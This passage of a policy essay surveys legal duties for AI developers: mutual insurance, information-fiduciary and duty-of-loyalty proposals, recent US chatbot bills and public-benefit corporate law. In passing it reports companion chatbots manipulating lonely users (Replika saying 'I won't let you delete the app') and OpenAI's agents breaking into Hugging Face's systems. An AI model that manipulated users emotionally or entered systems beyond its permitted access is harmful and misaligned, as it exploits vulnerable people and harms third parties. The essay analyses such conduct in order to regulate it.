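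Trout would create the missing financial pressure by requiring developers to buy insurance, preferably from a mutual company that they owned together. Each developer would have a vote on the insurer's board, and the insurer could inspect them all and charge careless ones higher premiums. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has a commercial interest in the idea. Commercial insurance can cover only about $20 billion in losses, but a catastrophe could cost far more. The nuclear operators formed their mutual insurer only after a meltdown, so AI developers may not form one unless the law requires it.

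## Duties imposed by law: information fiduciaries and proposals for AI developers

The White House Accord binds only the companies that signed it. A legislature could instead impose a duty on every developer. The best-developed proposal of this kind comes from privacy law, and it would protect a company's users rather than humanity as a whole.

### Information fiduciaries

Yale law professor Jack Balkin (2015) compared online companies to doctors and lawyers. A patient can't easily judge her doctor's work, but she has to tell him private things, and he encourages her to trust him. The law therefore forbids him to misuse what he learns. Balkin argued that many online companies are in a similar position, because they keep their operations secret, invite trust, and hold data whose later use their customers can't understand or monitor. He called them information fiduciaries. Their duties might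 be more limited than a doctor's, depending on the business and the kind of trust it encourages.

Balkin proposed duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Suppose a man who lives alone talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night. The company charges a monthly fee and has noticed that people who talk for longer are more likely to renew. The duty of care requires the company to protect his messages from hackers, and confidentiality forbids it from selling them to an insurer. Only loyalty forbids the company from training the chatbot to sound hurt when he says goodnight, because that would exploit his loneliness to increase its income.

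Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, describes Replika, a companion app whose maker once marketed it as a "therapist in your pocket". A therapist should help patients manage without therapy, but Replika's maker wanted users to keep paying. Some companions began romantic relationships with users and produced messages such as "I won't let you delete the app". The company later ended all the romantic relationships without warning. Boine thinks paid subscriptions would generally make AI companies more loyal to users, since the companies would depend on them for money, but the Replika case suggests otherwise, because a company can also profit when a subscriber stays lonely.

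Boine also points out that an AI assistant can harm people without misusing their data. For example, a company can design a goodnight message to make every user feel guilty without using private information about any of them. She would therefore base the duty on users' trust and the company's greater power, whether or not it collects their data.

### The dispute over divided loyalties

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen of Columbia Law School criticised Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main example was Facebook, whose directors already owe duties to shareholders and whose revenue comes from advertisers who want users' attention. Making the site less addictive would help users but hurt shareholders. In an online symposium on the article, Khan and Pozen wrote that they could hardly see how directors could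 put users first without dismantling the advertising business, a step Balkin had ruled out.

They also doubted the comparison with doctors. A doctor has to know a patient's symptoms, but Facebook can carry people's messages without tracking them across the internet. Patients also understand the basic terms of their treatment, whereas surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know it collected data to classify their interests. Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, replied on his blog TeachPrivacy that they had taken the comparison too literally, since he had wanted to adapt ideas from fiduciary law rather than apply it directly. The comparison fits chatbots better than Facebook, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a divorce has to give it the details and gets an answer specific to her situation.

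The conflict with shareholders is less serious than Khan and Pozen suggested. Tuch (2020) explains in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that Delaware law requires directors to keep their company within the law, and that they can be liable for deliberately breaking it even when doing so raises profits. If a statute forbids the companion company from manipulating lonely users, its directors owe shareholders no duty to do so, even if it would earn the company an extra $50 million a year. Tuch adds that financial companies have long owed duties to their clients without anyone finding these incompatible with directors' duties to shareholders.

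This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. Shareholders would still choose the directors, who would be tempted to read a vague duty as narrowly as its wording allowed. Tuch himself asks advocates to be more specific about what the duty requires. Existing company law does little to help users either. Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* that Delaware directors must already oversee how their company uses data, because the business depends on it. But directors owe that duty to the company, so users cannot enforce it if the company betrays them.

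Khan and Pozen also had a political objection. They thought Facebook did harm mainly through its market dominance and business model, and feared that a duty of loyalty would make legislators complacent about both. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (abstract reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw, 2020), Balkin agreed that fiduciary duties could not replace competition law, but argued that competition law alone might leave threats to privacy in place or make them worse. For example, ten small companies competing for a lonely user's attention might manipulate him more than one large company would.

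Balkin also proposed that online platforms accept fiduciary duties in return for keeping the broad immunity American law gives them for what their users post. A platform would also have to let other services connect to its own if they accepted the same duties, and let regulators inspect its algorithms. This may be a weaker offer to AI developers, because their models write the answers themselves and it is less clear that the immunity protects them.

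### A narrower duty of loyalty

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog tried to make loyalty more definite in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). According to a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2020), their duty would mainly ban a company from designing technology or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who have exposed themselves to the company. The company would not have to look after its users' welfare in general.

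An example from Richards and Hartzog, which Boine quotes, shows how a duty of loyalty differs from a duty of care. The retailer Target used its data to work out which customers were pregnant and sent them coupons. The customers disliked discovering that Target knew, so it hid the coupons among irrelevant ones, such as those for wine glasses and lawnmower blades. Target had not injured anyone in a way that a duty of care would cover, but it had used a secret about its customers to influence them for its own benefit, which they consider clearly disloyal.

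"Best interests" is still a broad phrase, so *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) sets out a model state law with a general duty and stricter, more specific ones. The specific duties cover what a company collects, how it personalises its service, whom it allows to see the data and how it influences people. A company could follow these rules without guessing what a judge would think, while the general duty would cover unforeseen tricks. Individuals could sue under the model law.

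In written answers to the US Senate, Hartzog (2023) applied the idea to chatbots. He argued that the more exposed people are to large language models, the more loyalty, care and confidentiality lawmakers should demand from the companies that deploy them.

### What legislators have done with the idea

Legislators have often used fiduciary language without imposing fiduciary duties. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 uses the term "data fiduciary" for anyone who decides why and how to process personal data. European law calls the same party a controller. The Act requires data fiduciaries to protect data and report breaches, and it bans advertising targeted at children, but does not impose a general duty to put people's interests first.

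| Measure | How far it got | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Law | In name only |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Left committee but did not pass | In name, with some specific rules that serve loyalty |
| Data Care Act, introduced again in December 2025 | US Senate committee | Yes, but only against serious harm or highly offensive uses of data |
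| North Carolina Senate Bill 963, May 2026 | State Senate committee | Yes, for both data and design |
| People-First Chatbot Bill, January 2026 | Model law, with a draft for Congress in July | No, but companies are liable for injuries without fault |

One title of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act was called "Duty of Loyalty". Richards and colleagues note that it contained no general duty of loyalty, although it limited companies to collecting the data they needed.

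Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act would impose a real duty on companies, but the threshold for breaching it is high. Under the U.S. Senate's *Data Care Act of 2021* (2021), a company could not use data that identifies a user to benefit itself at the user's expense, if this would foreseeably cause the user material physical or financial harm or would be "unexpected and highly offensive" to a reasonable user. According to a summary on Congress Docket, the version introduced on 18 December 2025, tracked in FastDemocracy's *S 3570*, has similar duties. Target's coupons might be offensive enough to breach this duty. The man with the chatbot would find the duty harder to invoke, because losing his evenings is not a physical or financial harm and the goodnight message may not use his data at all.

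The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026) would bar companies from designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. The maker of a companion chatbot would also need reasonably effective systems to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and would have to put users' psychological well-being ahead of its own interest in keeping them engaged.

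This wording avoids a problem that Boine expects in court. Judges often treat disloyalty as a matter of intention, and Replika's chief executive said the company had never meant its companions to behave as they did. In North Carolina a company could break the rule by failing to maintain a reasonable system, whatever it had intended.

The state attorney general or any user injured by a violation could enforce the duty. An injured user could recover actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, so 10,000 users with one violation each could recover at least $10 million. But the bill defines best interests as those "affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention", which does not help a judge decide when a conversation stops being good for someone. A widower who talks to a chatbot every night may be dependent on it and still be better off than he would be without it.

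Neither this bill nor its 2025 predecessor is known to have left committee. Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) reported in March that the 2025 bill was still in committee. A senator also tried to add a chatbot duty of loyalty to another bill, but the copy of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026) is stamped "tabled".

Legislators elsewhere have preferred specific rules. By mid-2026, twelve states had enacted laws on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker last updated on 23 June, has almost 90 entries and labels only one, the earlier North Carolina bill, as a duty of loyalty. It lists 13 enacted laws and describes nine as protecting people only from extreme harms. California's law, for example, requires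 companies to remind children to take breaks, as a California State Assembly analysis explains. A company can meet this requirement and still profit from the time children spend using its chatbot between reminders.

Congress has moved in the same direction. The GUARD Act, which a Senate committee approved in May, would require age checks and ban AI companions for under-18s, according to PYMNTS. Schatz, whose loyalty bill has made little progress, joined the Republican Ted Cruz in April to propose the CHATBOT Act. Its full title includes the word "Trust", but its main requirement is a family account through which parents can control how children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

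Specific rules can nevertheless prevent disloyal conduct. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would ban companies from using conversations to target advertising and make them liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. It treats a chatbot as a product, like a charger that starts a fire. The word "fiduciary" appears in the bill only in a list of professionals whose work a company may not claim its chatbot can match. An injured user would not have to prove disloyalty, but Target's customers, who suffered no injury, would have no claim under the liability rule.

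The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also affects the choice between these approaches. Axios reports that many state laws on children's online safety have failed under it. Balkin expected fiduciary duties to survive such challenges, since the law already restricts what doctors and lawyers may do with what they learn about patients and clients. Khan and Pozen thought this advantage was probably illusory, given the Supreme Court's recent decisions.

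### When loyalty to users harms other people

Even a perfect duty of loyalty would not make an AI company a trustee for society, because the duty would be owed only to users. A loyal assistant might help a landlord write a letter that frightens his tenants out of claiming their rights. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face was not relying on OpenAI as a user, so a duty to users would have given it no claim.

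North Carolina's bill shows how easily a law built on loyalty to users can overlook other people. It requires companies to respond when a user reveals that he intends to harm himself or someone else. In both cases they must give priority to "the safety and well-being of users", even when the user is planning to attack his neighbour, whose safety then matters more.

Boine tries to cover both interests with one duty. The user would be the main beneficiary, and the company would owe society a more limited duty not to cause harm. An assistant would do what its user asked unless this posed a risk to society. Congress would create the duty, and an agency such as the FTC would set standards, carry out routine and surprise audits, publish annual reports and impose penalties. This order of priorities is sensible and similar to the one lawyers already work under, since they must serve their clients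 but may not help them commit fraud.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a risk to society. Almost any useful answer about chemistry or computer security carries some risk. Until the agency had written detailed standards, each company would set the limit for itself, as Anthropic did with the Department of Defense. Boine acknowledges that much more work is needed before auditors can measure loyalty, and harm to society is harder to measure than loyalty to one person.

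### Proposals for a duty to society

A more direct approach would strengthen the law on public benefit corporations (PBCs). Delaware requires PBC directors to balance profit against other interests, but the public cannot enforce that duty. The Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, which the lawyer William Clark drafted for the non-profit B Lab, is stricter about disclosure and requires a company to publish a report every year and measure itself against an independent standard. Only insiders, mainly directors and shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, can enforce it, however, so a member of the public could not sue a developer even if its report showed that it had fallen short.

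Goldblatt, in the abstract on LexBlog, doubts that even a tighter public benefit corporation (PBC) law would work for an AI developer. Legislators designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, so it protects directors who give up some profit. OpenAI started with a mission and added profit, and Goldblatt argues that the same protection now covers directors who give up some of the mission. Goldblatt thinks that a reform removing the rule that excuses directors from paying damages would still not address steady commercial pressure that never leads to a formal decision, and that the benefit to humanity is so broad that a court has no benchmark for judging how directors balanced it against profit.

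A Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, raised a similar concern in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). A Meta stockholder had argued that directors should serve stockholders as investors in the whole economy, not only in one company. Laster held that directors owe their duties to their own company and its stockholders. He warned that under the stockholder's rule, courts might have to decide whether directors had proved that their actions "did not harm the economy as a whole". A duty to humanity would be even harder to judge, since a court would also have to weigh deaths, freedom and the interests of people not yet born.

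Courts can decide narrower questions, such as whether a developer tested a dangerous model without adequate containment or failed to report an accident within a set time. But duties this precise are ordinary safety regulation, which Bebchuk and Tallarita recommended. They do not depend on the company being anyone's trustee, and they can apply equally to a company that has never claimed to serve humanity.

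Representatives of the public could also sit on a company's board, where they might notice things no statute had anticipated. In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the law professor Christopher Stone proposed public directors for large corporations, who would protect the public mainly by asking questions and voting. The strongest objection is that they would have too little power. Fried and Reiter quote Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who argue that such directors usually lack shareholders' backing or financial leverage, which makes their influence "largely symbolic". OpenAI's independent directors had a majority in 2023 and still could not make Sam Altman's dismissal last. A public director with a single vote could achieve even less by voting, but she might be more effective if the law let her report what she saw to an attorney general.

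Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act (2018) would have required every American company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter, and its directors to consider everyone the business affects. A state attorney general could have asked a federal office to revoke the charter of a company that had repeatedly and seriously broken the law. Employees would have elected at least 40% of the board, but they might not have spoken for the public, as OpenAI's staff showed when nearly all of them demanded Altman's return.

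A simpler reform would let attorneys general sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public benefit, much as they can already enforce the purposes of a charity. This would give Anthropic's mission a public enforcer for the first time. However, officials might use the power for their own ends. For example, an attorney general who disliked Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms could have sued the directors, claiming that the refusal harmed the public. Requiring proof of a specific breach would reduce this risk, but it would also bring back the difficulty of defining a breach.

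Any of these duties would favour companies that fall outside them. A tougher PBC law would bind Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm but not Google or Meta, which are ordinary companies, and it would give future founders a reason to choose another legal form. Warren's revenue test would cover large American companies whatever their legal form. North Carolina's bill would apply to almost any business that offers chatbots to people in the state, wherever it is incorporated. Neither approach would easily reach a foreign laboratory whose model Americans download and run on their own computers.
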